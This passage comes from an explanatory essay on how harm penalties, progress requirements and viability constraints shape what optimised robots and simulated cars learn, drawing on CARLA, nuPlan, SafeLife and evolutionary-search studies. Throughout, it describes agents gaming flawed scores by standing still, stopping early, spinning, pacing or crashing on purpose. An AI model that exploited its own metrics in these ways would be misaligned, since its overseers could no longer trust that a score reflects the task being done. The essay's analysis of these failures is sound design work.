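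*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2.1 formula and lets cars drive on. The tests use the validation routes because the official test server is inactive. TransFuser++ scores 4.44 after completing 39 per cent of the distance on average. It earned a similar score, 5.10, under the old formula by stopping after 11 per cent. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous traffic situations, also uses the 2.1 formula.

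*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports the normalised score on the long validation routes and the official driving score on two benchmarks with shorter routes. Its car, which gets the positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator, has a normalised score of 28.6 and completes 90.6 per cent of the validation routes. TransFuser++ without early stopping has a normalised score of 4.94, but it has to interpret camera and laser data, so this isn't a direct comparison of driving skill.

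The old formula is still common on shorter routes. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) uses it on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes reported to be about 2 kilometres each, and on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The incentive to stop is much smaller at 2 kilometres, but it remains. Assuming a steady infraction rate, a car that would score 22.5 by finishing, about the score of the paper's starting model, could reach only 24.7 by stopping at the best point. The paper's improved models score above 37, where stopping early would no longer raise the score by this calculation.

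*BLUE* (2026), which also uses Longest6 v2, reports route completion and the infraction penalty alongside the driving score. With those figures, a reader can tell a car that drove badly from one that didn't drive far.

Renz and colleagues say the trade-off doesn't arise on Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes. But Bench2Drive leaves slow driving out of its driving score and reports speed separately, as "efficiency". *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the driving model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 when slow driving counts against it and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which also allow more time.

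Bench2Drive's comfort score rewards standing still more directly. It divides each run into one-second segments and counts the share in which the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes) stay within set limits. A stationary car passes every segment, so its score keeps improving the longer it stands there. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight driving models and found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent stationary, with the models that got stuck most often ranking as the most comfortable.

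They also found programming errors in the comfort score, including a wrong sampling rate that doubled the measured jerk. Correcting those errors wasn't enough, because the score still counted a stopped car's seconds as comfortable. When they scored comfort per metre driven instead, its correlation with stationary time fell to 0.06.

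## Can a minimum-activity requirement rule out inactive solutions?

Both repairs to the CARLA score still let a car trade distance against infractions. A *viability constraint* instead sets a minimum level of progress, such as reaching the goal, that every candidate must meet. The search rejects any candidate that misses the minimum, however little harm it does, and compares harm only among the rest.

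In the corridor, the designer could require all ten robots to reach the exit within 60 seconds, then choose the plan with the fewest collisions among those that pass. A plan that leaves the robots at the entrance has no collisions, but it fails the requirement, so it ranks below any plan that passes.

A minimum-activity requirement works only if the search can find candidates that pass it and no candidate can pass without doing the task.

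### What to do with candidates that fail

The simplest method is to discard inactive solutions. *Constraint-Handling* (2013), a set of course notes on evolutionary algorithms, calls this the "death penalty". The program rejects any candidate that violates a constraint and generates new ones until one passes. This saves computation because the program does no further work on the rejected candidates.

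A minimum-activity requirement that discards failures breaks down when nearly every early candidate fails. One robot stepping at random gets out in time in only about 1.6 per cent of runs, so ten moving independently would all get out in time in about one run in a billion billion. If every failure is discarded, a robot that nearly got out is treated the same as one that never moved, and the search has no information about which candidates are closer to succeeding.

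Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, keeps the failures and ranks them. His program compares candidates two at a time, using three rules:

- A candidate that meets the constraints beats one that doesn't.
- If both meet them, the one with the better objective wins.
- If neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Suppose the violation in the corridor is the total distance the robots still have to walk. Ten robots at the entrance are 200 metres short in total. Ten robots that stop after 5 metres are 150 metres short, so they rank higher even though they average 0.5 collisions, because collisions don't affect the ranking until a plan gets everyone out. This only helps if the violation is graded finely enough. If it counted missing arrivals instead of metres, both groups would be ten short, and the search would again have nothing to guide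 it towards the exit.

Deb's rules never compare harm with violation, so they need no penalty weight. He illustrates the problems with weights using a standard engineering task, designing a cheap welded beam within five limits on strength and shape. With a small penalty for breaking the limits, 13 of 50 runs found no acceptable beam in 40,080 tries. With large penalties, every run found one, but most of the best results were over 50 per cent worse than the best known design. The first acceptable beam had such a large advantage over the others that its copies took over the population.

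Deb's own rules give the first passing candidate the same kind of advantage, so he adds a mechanism that preserves variety among passing candidates. Without it, a search for a corridor plan could settle on the first one that got all ten robots out, even if it was clumsy.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's minimal criteria novelty search (2010) sets a minimum but has no conventional objective. Like other forms of novelty search, it rewards unfamiliar behaviour, but only in candidates that meet the minimum. Here too, the search has no guidance until a candidate passes, so it may need to start with one that does.

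*Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition* (Maesani, Fernando and Floreano, 2014) avoids this problem by starting with limits so wide that every random candidate passes. The program then tightens the limits until at least a set fraction of the population fails, and removes those candidates. The survivors produce mutated copies to replace them, and the program tightens the limits again. This continues until the limits reach the designer's targets. In the corridor, the minimum distance could start at 0 metres and rise to 20.

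This method found more distinct solutions than a standard evolutionary algorithm on nine of ten test problems and about as many on the tenth, but it needed more simulations. Each problem had only two parameters, while a neural network that controls a robot can have thousands. Maesani and colleagues leave open how well the method works with more than two.

The order in which the limits tighten could also matter. If the corridor had a maximum number of collisions as well as a minimum distance, tightening the collision limit first would remove the robots that walk and keep the ones that stand still. Maesani and colleagues tighten all the limits together, but suggest that some may need to tighten at a different pace.

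They took inspiration from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, but "viable" has a different meaning there. In Aubin's theory, a state is viable if the system can stay within given limits from then on. A robot standing safely at the entrance is viable in that sense because it can stay there forever without breaking a limit, whereas a constraint that requires arrival excludes it.

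### Limiting harm or requiring success

Reinforcement learning researchers usually handle constraints with a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) describe in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earns rewards and incurs costs, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within set limits. Safety researchers normally use the reward for the task and the costs for harm, so the constraints limit harm but don't require any minimum task performance.

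With a ceiling of zero, this can make inaction compulsory, as it would in the corridor, where every step carries some risk.

Sometimes the algorithm misses a harmless way of doing the task. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show in *SB-TRPO* how this can happen with Constrained Policy Optimization, a common method that cuts harm as fast as it can when a limit is broken. In their example, the agent has to enter a second state to earn its reward, and one of the two actions available there can cause harm. The best policy enters and takes the other action. But an untrained agent sometimes takes the harmful one, so entering more often raises expected harm. The algorithm therefore never makes the agent more likely to enter than it was at the start.

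Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm requires only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cut in harm at each update, so the agent can still learn to act safely in the second state instead of avoiding it. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the highest reward that any harmless policy can earn. In the corridor, the only harmless policy would still be to stand at the entrance.

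To rule out inaction, the designer has to constrain success as well. Roy and colleagues do this with a *success constraint*, which requires the agent to succeed at the main task at some minimum rate. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

J_S(π) ≥ d

where J_S(π) measures how often policy π succeeds and d is the minimum.

An untrained agent may almost never reach the goal, so requiring a minimum success rate gives it little to learn from on its own. Roy and colleagues address this by tying the constraint to the main reward, which also gives credit for progress towards the goal. While the success rate is too low, the training algorithm increases the weight on that reward, so the agent can improve by getting closer to the goal long before it first reaches it.

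### An evacuation score that counts people first

Cotta and Gallardo (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Optimizing Emergency Exit Placement in Indoor Environments*, build the minimum-activity requirement into the score. Their program chooses where to put three, four or five emergency exits in a room full of obstacles, then simulates 100 people trying to leave within 60 seconds. The search controls only the exits. The simulated people head for the exits on their own, but some are still inside when time runs out if the exits are poorly placed.

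A lower score is better. If everyone gets out, the score is

t_last / T + t_mean / T²

where t_last is the time at which the last person leaves, t_mean is the average time, and T is the 60-second limit. If anyone is still inside, the score is

N + d_min / D + d_sum / (nD²)

where N is the number of people left inside and n is the number who started. The program measures how far each remaining person is from the nearest exit. The smallest of these distances is d_min, their total is d_sum, and D is the room's diagonal.

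This is close to a *lexicographic* score, which compares candidates on the most important goal first and uses each later goal only to break ties. The number of people left inside comes first, and exit times count only when that number is zero. Otherwise, the distance term shows which of two failed designs came closer to getting one more person out.

The table compares two invented designs for a hall of 40 by 30 metres, which has a diagonal of 50 metres.

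| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| People left inside | 0 | 1 |
| Last person to leave | 55 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Average time of those who left | 30 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Remaining person's distance from an exit | – | 1 metre |
| Score | 0.925 | 1.020 |

Design B looks far better on average exit time. It scores worse than design A on Cotta and Gallardo's score because it loses a full point for leaving one person behind and none of its fast exits count. Design A's score would barely change if its average time were 50 seconds.

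The scores for complete and incomplete evacuations overlap slightly. A complete evacuation can score above 1 only if the last person leaves within the final second, and it could then score worse than a design that leaves someone just short of an exit. Counting each person left inside as 2 points would remove the overlap.

Averaging is a bigger weakness in this defence. Cotta and Gallardo score each design on 20 starting positions of the crowd and take the mean. Suppose design A scores 0.925 on all 20, while design B leaves one person inside, a metre from an exit, in one of them and scores 1.020 there. If design B's last person leaves a third of a second sooner in each of the other 19, it gets a lower average and ranks as the better design despite leaving someone behind. To prevent this, the designer could add up the people left inside across all 20 starting positions and compare designs on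 that total before comparing times.

With three exits, even the best designs left about four people inside on average in the easiest room and about 17 in one of the most cluttered. A rule that rejected any design that left someone behind would have rejected all of them. Cotta and Gallardo's score measures how badly a design fails, so their search could still rank designs, mainly by the number of people left inside. The distance term helps to separate designs that leave the same number.

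### Progress conditions for simulated cars

The driving benchmark nuPlan uses a much lower minimum. Motional's *nuPlan Planning Challenge* explains that the benchmark compares each simulated car with an expert driver's recorded trip along the same road. It calculates a progress ratio,

min(1, max(car's progress, 0.1) / max(expert's progress, 0.1))

with both distances in metres. If the ratio is below 0.2, the car scores zero for that scenario. It also scores zero for serious failures such as hitting a pedestrian through its own fault. Otherwise, the score is mainly a weighted average of four measures: time to collision (weight 5), the progress ratio (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

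Suppose the expert drives 100 metres and the simulated car does everything perfectly except cover the distance.

| Distance driven | Weighted average alone | With the progress condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0.69 | 0 |
| 19 metres | 0.75 | 0 |
| 21 metres | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 metres | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The condition cuts the score of a car that never moves from more than two-thirds of the maximum to zero, but a car that drives 21 metres and stops still gets three-quarters. The stopped car is also fairly safe from penalties, since nuPlan doesn't treat a collision as the car's fault if the car is stationary. If driving on would otherwise earn a perfect score, stopping gives a higher expected score when the chance of an at-fault collision on the rest of the trip is above one in four. Only a bad driver has a risk that high, but a search starts with bad drivers.

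Unlike a fixed minimum distance, a comparison with an expert doesn't penalise a car for staying still when the expert did too. If the expert spent the whole scenario waiting at a red light, both distances count as 0.1 metres, so the ratio is 1 and a stationary car passes with full marks. The ratio is also 1 when the expert has no assigned route, as in a car park, so a car that stays still passes there even if the expert drove.

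Another way to enforce activity is to end the run as soon as the agent stops. In *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) trained a simulated car to join a motorway from a ramp at 50 to 60 miles per hour. The car earned 1 point for merging and lost 1 for a collision. If it stopped, it lost 0.5 points and the run ended. CARLA's blocked-car rule also ended the run, but without a penalty.

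Under these rules, a car that can merge reliably scores worse by parking on the ramp, but a car early in training may still do better by stopping. Leaving aside smaller penalties and the timing of rewards, an attempt that succeeds with probability p has an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is below −0.5 when p is less than 0.25, so a car that crashes in more than three-quarters of its attempts would do better to stop. The trained cars succeeded far more often than that. In about 19,000 test merges for each version of the reward, Lin and colleagues report only a few stops, and no collisions when the penalty for jerky driving was small or absent.

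A car could in principle get around the rule by crawling. Lin and colleagues don't penalise slow driving directly, because they discount later rewards. Each step of 0.1 seconds reduces the value of a future point by 1 per cent. This encourages a car to hurry if it is likely to succeed, but it also shrinks future penalties, so a car that is likely to crash gains by delaying. If it slowed to 0.1 metres per second with 20 metres of ramp left, it would take 200 seconds to reach the motorway, and discounting would reduce the penalty for even a certain crash to almost nothing. Its score would be close to 0, which is better than stopping or making an attempt with less than an even chance of success. Lin and colleagues report no such behaviour, and a deadline for merging would prevent it.

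### Settling at the minimum

A search that minimises harm gains nothing from activity beyond the required minimum. If the designer requires nine of ten robots to arrive, the best plan leaves one at the entrance and lowers the expected number of collisions from 2 to 1.8. If she requires only five, the best plan leaves five at the entrance, and the expected number falls to 1.

The mathematics of constrained optimisation predicts this. The learner can enforce the requirement with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is a weight that changes during training. In the corridor, it would maximise

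λ × (arrivals − 9) − collisions

while raising λ whenever too few robots arrive and lowering it whenever more than nine do. Each robot that walks out adds λ points and costs 0.2 in expected collisions, so λ settles around 0.2. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general rule: if a multiplier is above zero at the optimum, the constraint is tight, which means the policy meets it with nothing to spare.

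In this example, λ may never settle smoothly. The best response switches from sending nobody to sending all ten as λ rises past 0.2, so the learner could swing between the two. Wagner and colleagues describe several methods for damping such oscillations.

The search also determines which robots stay inactive. If one robot had to cross a busier part of the corridor and averaged 0.6 collisions on the way, leaving it inactive would improve the score the most. A minimum for the whole group therefore tends to leave the hardest cases unsolved, and these may be the ones the designer cares about most.

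A policy can meet a minimum for average activity and still leave every agent inactive in some runs. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under constraints may have to choose its actions at random. If the requirement is nine arrivals on average, a policy could send all ten robots in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth. It would also average 1.8 collisions. An evacuation planner who required 90 per cent of people to get out on average could end up with a plan under which nobody leaves in one fire out of ten. The designer has to decide whether the minimum applies to each agent, to each run or only to the average.

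Candidates can also pass by luck. Suppose a plan uses ten robots, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of arriving. All ten arrive in about 60 per cent of runs, so a search that tests each plan once will often accept this one when the requirement is ten arrivals. Testing the winner on fresh runs reveals the problem. Cotta and Gallardo did this with 980 new starting positions for each room. In the easiest room with three exits, their best design averaged 4.07 during the search but 5.96 in the new tests, which means about two more people were still inside when time ran out. They suspect the search had fitted its designs too closely to the 20 positions it trained on.

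### Moving without getting anywhere

A robot can sometimes meet a minimum-activity requirement without going anywhere. Movement is easier to measure than arrival, and even a beginner can manage it, but it can include turning on the spot. Nav2, a software package for navigating real robots, has a *PoseProgressChecker* that counts a robot as making progress if it moves 0.5 metres or turns 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) within 10 seconds. A robot turning on the spot at 3 degrees per second would pass.

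That is a reasonable way to detect when a working robot is stuck, since a robot often has to turn before it can drive on. It would be a poor viability constraint, because ten robots in the corridor could satisfy it by spinning at the entrance for the full 60 seconds, with no collisions.

Removing the rotation option would help only a little. A robot that shuffled half a metre every 10 seconds, back and forth or in a small circle, would walk 3 metres in a minute. The search would choose this behaviour because its expected number of collisions would be 0.03, compared with 0.2 for walking to the exit.

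Requiring a total distance of 20 metres would remove that saving if every metre carried the same risk. Otherwise, a robot could pace up and down the safest stretch, as it could when the score was collisions per kilometre. Measuring progress towards the exit is better, since pacing adds nothing to it, but a minimum of 5 metres would still produce robots that walk 5 metres and stop. A partial requirement is most useful as a step towards requiring full arrival, as in Maesani and colleagues' method, which keeps tightening the limits.

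### When no candidate can pass

A minimum can also be impossible to meet. If the designer asked for ten arrivals within 15 seconds, no plan could pass, because the robots need 20 seconds to walk to the exit.

A minimum-activity requirement is meant to stop the search from optimizing safety alone, but if no plan meets it, the outcome depends on how the program enforces it. If the program discards failing plans, it keeps generating candidates forever. If it uses Deb's rules, it ranks plans only by how far they fall short of the requirement, so it ignores collisions. It would rank a plan with fifty collisions above a plan with none if the first got the robots a centimetre closer to the exit.

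With a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on a constraint keeps growing while the agent violates it. Roy and colleagues warn that very large multipliers cause huge updates that destabilise training, even when the agent could meet the constraint but is slow to learn how. They rescale the weights to always add up to 1, which keeps the updates manageable but leaves little weight for anything else while the constraint is violated.

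An impossible minimum is easy to notice because no candidate ever passes, but a search that is too weak can produce the same result. If a hand-written policy passes, the minimum is possible and the search is too weak. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was realistic before choosing their limits.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

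A sceptic could argue that viability constraints only move the specification problem, because the designer must now choose the right minimum instead of the right reward, and she can get that wrong too. Roy and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a badly chosen cost function can still produce unforeseen behaviour and that sensible limits are hard to guess.

One answer is to constrain only yes-or-no events, so that each limit is a rate that a person can understand. In one task, a simulated character has to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time and staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time. A designer can set these numbers without knowing the scale of the reward.

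Finding penalty weights that gave the same result was much harder. Roy and colleagues tried seven weights for each requirement. With these two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still did the task well. When they added a third, that the character should almost never run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked. A finer search or an experienced engineer might have done better, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each new requirement.

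A constraint can't fix a bad definition of the task. Requiring robots to keep moving fails as completely as requiring them not to collide, because they can meet either requirement without arriving. If the definition is sound, however, an error in a constraint's number does less damage than an error in the value assigned to each arrival. In the corridor, raising that value from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the number of arrivals from zero to ten. A designer who instead requires nine arrivals when she needs ten gets one too few.

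A strict minimum puts no limit on the harm done to meet it. If all ten robots had to arrive and the tenth could get out only by causing fifty collisions, it would still have to go. The designer was willing to accept a couple of collisions for ten arrivals, but a minimum number of arrivals doesn't let her specify how many collisions would be too many.

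## How should harm and progress be weighed in one score?

A designer can set how many collisions an arrival is worth by awarding points for progress and subtracting a *penalty term* for each collision. The search then maximises the total. The robots walk carelessly if the penalty is too small and don't walk at all if it is too large.

### The switching point

Suppose each metre towards the exit earns w points and each collision costs c points. At the corridor's rate of 0.01 collisions per metre, a robot that walks x metres has an expected score of

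x · (w − 0.01c)

The amount in brackets is the same for every metre, so the robot scores highest by walking all 20 metres if the amount is positive and by staying at the entrance if it is negative. The best choice changes at c = 100w, which is 5 points per collision if each metre earns 0.05 points.

| Cost of a collision | Stands still | Walks 10 metres | Walks 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
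| 4.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5.1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 0 | −1.50 | −3.00 |

The robot doesn't stop halfway, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4.9 doesn't make it any safer, because this robot has only one way of walking.

A moderate penalty becomes useful if the robot can also walk carefully. Suppose careful walking cuts the risk to 0.004 collisions per metre but earns only 0.04 points per metre, because the designer also deducts points for time. The robot then walks normally when the collision penalty is below about 1.7 points, walks carefully when it is between 1.7 and 10, and stands still when it is above 10. A designer who tries several penalties is looking for that middle range.

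The switching point rises as the robot learns. It is 0.83 points per collision for the untrained robot from the earlier example, which has 0.06 collisions per metre, and 5 for the trained robot. A penalty of 1 would therefore suit the trained robot but keep the untrained one at the entrance. One remedy is to start training with a low penalty and raise it later.

### Compromises that no weights select

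Some reasonable plans never score highest under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose robots left at the entrance get in the way of the ones that walk. Sending five robots causes 1.2 collisions on average, while sending all ten causes 2. Let each arrival earn v points and each collision lose 1. Sending five beats sending none only if v is above 0.24, and it beats sending ten only if v is below 0.16, so no value of v makes sending five the best plan.

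A designer who could accept at most 1.5 collisions would still want the plan with five robots. She can get it by setting 1.5 collisions as a limit and maximising arrivals within it. The weighted sum does not select this plan because the other two plans average 1 collision for five arrivals, and this plan causes more collisions than that.

When harm grows faster than progress, changing the weight on progress changes the best number of walking robots gradually. For example, if collisions come mainly from crowding and number 0.02n² when n robots walk, and each walking robot's progress is worth v collisions, the best n is about 25v. Raising v from 0.2 to 0.4 then raises the best number from five robots to ten.

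The designer can also make the penalty nonlinear. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, studied this in simulated pedestrians meant to walk at a comfortable 1.33 metres per second. When the penalty was proportional to the difference from that speed, the best speed was the maximum of 2 metres per second if the penalty's weight was below about 0.09, and exactly 1.33 if it was above. When the penalty grew with a higher power of the difference, such as its square, the best speed changed gradually with the weight.

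### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

Researchers usually look for a workable penalty by training with several and comparing the results, which they call a *sweep*. In an early example, *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) trained a simulated robot arm with two joints to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The arm earned 2 points for every step within 3 centimetres of the target and lost a little for its distance from it. A collision ended the run.

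| Collision penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 | The arm never learned to avoid the obstacle |
| 100 | Similar reward to a penalty of 200, but twice as many collisions |
| 200 | Similar reward to a penalty of 100, with half the collisions |
| 1,000 | Fewer collisions, but the arm stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets |

A run lasted at most 200 steps, so the arm could earn at most 400 points for being near the target. The lowest collision penalty cancelled out the points from ten steps near the target, while the highest exceeded the most the arm could earn in two runs.

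Pham and colleagues rely mostly on a separate program, rather than the score, to prevent collisions. Before the arm moves, the program replaces any unsafe action with the closest safe one. The arm can then learn without colliding, provided the program's safety constraints describe the obstacles correctly.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a penalty of about 0.05 points worked best for twelve pedestrians crossing a circle. The pedestrians reached their goals less reliably when the penalty was much higher or lower. In another test, 50 pedestrians had to pass through a crossing of two corridors, and most stayed where they were when the penalty was 20.

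The same 20-point penalty that was too small for the robot arm was far too large for the pedestrians. A pedestrian lost 20 points at every step of contact, and each second had 12 steps, so one second of contact took away 240 points. In the study's standard reward, reaching the goal earned 10 points and each metre of progress earned 1. The size of a penalty is therefore hard to judge without knowing the other rewards and penalties in the score and how often the penalty applies.

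SafeLife, a test environment for side effects, shows how abrupt the change can be. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. An agent has to create patterns, remove them or find an exit, while disturbing as few of the other patterns as possible. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a report from Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, describes sweeps on all three tasks.

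In pattern removal, changing the penalty's weight made little difference below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero as the agents gave up the task. No weight gave both good performance and few side effects, because performance fell before side effects did.

A perfect optimiser couldn't produce that middle range. If a higher penalty leads it to give up some reward, it must cause fewer side effects, or its old policy would still score higher. When reward and side effects both get worse, the learner is probably failing to find the best policy, or the test levels differ from the training levels in some way that matters. A better training method might therefore find compromises that this sweep missed.

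Pattern creation went worse. Every agent in the sweep scored below an agent that does nothing. The test score, which Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* explains, is

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where reward is the share of the available reward the agent collects, length is the number of steps it takes, and side effects are the share of patterns it disrupts. An agent that never acts scores about zero. In an earlier baseline run, an agent collected about 0.3 of the reward in about 800 steps, which is worth 27.5 points. Disrupting 14 per cent of the patterns would cancel all of that.

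In navigation, larger penalties reduced the side effects but left them substantial. The agents could have crossed a region of robust patterns instead of a fragile one, but they didn't reliably learn to tell the two apart at any penalty level, which limited how much a larger penalty could help.

A small penalty for collisions can work well on an agent that already knows the task. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to guide many kinds of robot through simulated houses. The policy first learned by imitating expert routes, then by reinforcement learning that gave 10 points for finding the target object. Adding a penalty of 0.1 points per collision cut the collision rate from 7.77 to 4.03 per cent and raised the share of runs without any collision from 46.9 to 60.6 per cent. The success rate fell only from 67.6 to 66.3 per cent.

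At that penalty, a hundred collisions would cancel one success, so there was little danger of the robot giving up. Because of the imitation stage, it also never had to discover how to walk while being penalized for its mistakes. Eftekhar and colleagues tested only one penalty, so their result doesn't show how much higher the penalty could go.

### Charging for standing still

Another option is to penalize inaction. *Mean Field Game and Control for Switching Hybrid Systems* (K. C. and Lee, 2024) models a crowd leaving a room in an emergency. Each person receives a penalty for effort, which grows with the square of their speed and with the density of the crowd around them, and a fixed penalty of 1/3200 per unit of time until they get out. Without the time penalty, standing still would carry no penalty and nobody would have a reason to leave.

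The fixed time penalty discourages standing still only if people have enough time to leave. On an empty floor, the total penalty for covering a distance is lowest at the walking speed where the effort penalty per second equals the time penalty per second. Each second of walking then adds twice the penalty of a second of standing, so walking out scores better than waiting only if it takes less than half the time limit.

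The same arithmetic applies to the energy formula that Kwiatkowski and colleagues use to judge their pedestrians' efficiency. A person uses 2.23 joules per kilogram each second while standing, and twice that while walking at 1.33 metres per second. Under a short time limit, a pedestrian who never leaves can use less energy than one who arrives. In the crossing test, energy use was lowest at the penalty that kept most pedestrians still. With other settings, one group often walked to its destination while the other stayed still, which gave very low energy use and a success rate of 50 per cent.

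Discounting, which makes later rewards and costs count for less, can tip the balance towards standing still even when the time limit is long enough. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider a pedestrian with 8 metres to walk and 200 steps, or 16.7 seconds, to do it. Their formula gives these energy costs, in joules per kilogram:

| | Walks to the goal | Stands until time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 27 | 37 |
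| Each step counts 1 per cent less than the last | 19 | 16 |

The walker incurs all its penalties in the first six seconds, when they count for about 70 per cent of their full value on average. Most of the standing pedestrian's penalties come after that, when they count for less than half.

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target. It earned its main reward only in the last second but was penalized throughout for things like motor effort, and these penalties were larger when it walked. Because of discounting, the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

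Suppose the trip takes ten time steps, each with a penalty of 1 point, and penalties are discounted by 1 per cent for every time step that passes, including time spent waiting. The discounted penalties total 9.6 points if the robot leaves at once, but only 3.9 if it waits 90 steps first.

Rudin and colleagues added a small *stalling penalty* that applies whenever the robot's speed is below 0.1 metres per second and it is more than 0.5 metres from the target. The distance condition lets the robot arrive early and wait there. The penalty discourages standing still but doesn't ensure progress, because a robot could in principle avoid it by drifting slightly faster than the threshold.

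The robot also received a temporary reward for moving in the right direction, which the training program removed once the robot was earning half of the maximum task reward. This helped the robot get started without affecting which policy was best in the end.

A charge for stillness can also depend on where the agent stops. Ibork, Won and Das (2026), in *Z-Merge*, train cars to join a motorway using a weighted sum of six terms, for efficiency, safety, comfort, queue length, lane changes and deadlock. The deadlock penalty applies while a car is on the acceleration lane and equals

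exp(−(x − L)² / 10L)

where x is the car's position and L is the length of the lane. On a 200-metre lane, it is 1 at the end, 0.82 with 20 metres left, 0.29 with 50 metres left and less than 0.01 at the halfway point. This puts growing pressure on a car that is running out of road. But a car that parks at the start of the lane pays almost nothing, so the terms for efficiency and queue length have to get it moving.

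### Multiplying instead of adding

In a weighted sum, a very good result on one term can make up for a complete failure on another. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, avoided this by multiplying three terms. They evolved neural networks to drive Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, around a looped corridor. All the trials took place on the physical robot, but the search worked as it would in a simulator. The fitness at each step was

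V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the proximity sensor closest to an obstacle. All three run from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to invented values and compares the product with a plain average of the three factors.

| Behaviour | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
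| Stands still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spins on the spot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pushes against a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Drives along the corridor | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

The speed factor penalises standing still. The straightness factor penalises spinning, which would otherwise be a safe way to keep the wheels turning. The obstacle factor penalises pushing against a wall, where the wheels can turn without moving the robot. If the score averaged these factors instead of multiplying them, each of these behaviours would score almost as well as driving.

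Robots scored by this product drove poorly at first. In the first generations, the best robots crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, covering less than their own width in a 24-second trial, and most of the others rotated on the spot. By about the 50th generation, the best robots were driving smooth laps without touching the walls. Their top speed settled at 48 millimetres per second, although the motors could reach 80. Floreano and Mondada explain that the sensors updated only every 0.3 seconds, so a faster robot would often have hit a wall before detecting it.

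The formula has no term for progress toward a destination. A robot could score well by driving back and forth along one safe stretch, or in a wide circle in an open room. Multiplication can also favour an unwanted compromise, as when CARLA's driving score rewarded cars for stopping after a tenth of the route.

### Circling and crashing

Rewarding an agent for movement can stop it from standing still but lead it to move without achieving anything. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

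The same thing can happen in the corridor if a robot earns 0.05 points for each metre towards the exit and loses nothing for walking back. If each collision loses the robot 1 point, walking straight out scores 0.8. Pacing one metre forward and one metre back earns 0.05 points and loses 0.02 to expected collisions, a gain of 0.03 every two seconds. With a 60-second limit, the best plan is to pace for 40 seconds and then leave, which scores 1.4, and without a limit the robot would do best to pace forever.

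To keep a robot from collecting reward by pacing back and forth, Eftekhar and colleagues reward it only when it gets closer to the target than it has been at any earlier point in the run. A robot that paces over the same metre earns reward only the first time it crosses that metre towards the target.

Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023), in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*, foresaw that a simulated robot trained to avoid obstacles, with no destination, could learn to drive in circles. The robot couldn't stand still, because every available action moved it forwards, but it earned 0.1 points for each step without a collision, so circling would earn the maximum reward. They therefore also tested it on a narrow circuit where it couldn't circle without hitting a wall. Their best version collided in 48 per cent of runs on the circuit, compared with 42 per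 cent among the training obstacles, so it had evidently learned more than how to circle.

Deducting points for elapsed time has a different side effect. If a collision ends the run, it also stops the deductions, so an agent that is likely to score badly may do better by crashing early. Pham and colleagues note that at their lowest penalty, the arm's best strategy could include hitting the obstacle to start a new run.

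*Sight Over Site*, the study of an inspection robot that rotated on the spot until time ran out, gives enough detail to work this out. The robot earned up to 0.2 points per step for facing its target and paid 0.05 for each step. Both a collision and running out of time cost 10 points, and a run lasted up to 100 steps. Leaving discounting aside, the scores for a robot that never finds a viewpoint are roughly:

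| Behaviour | Without the lingering penalty | With the lingering penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stays put, facing the target | 5 | −43 |
| Crashes immediately | −10 | −10 |

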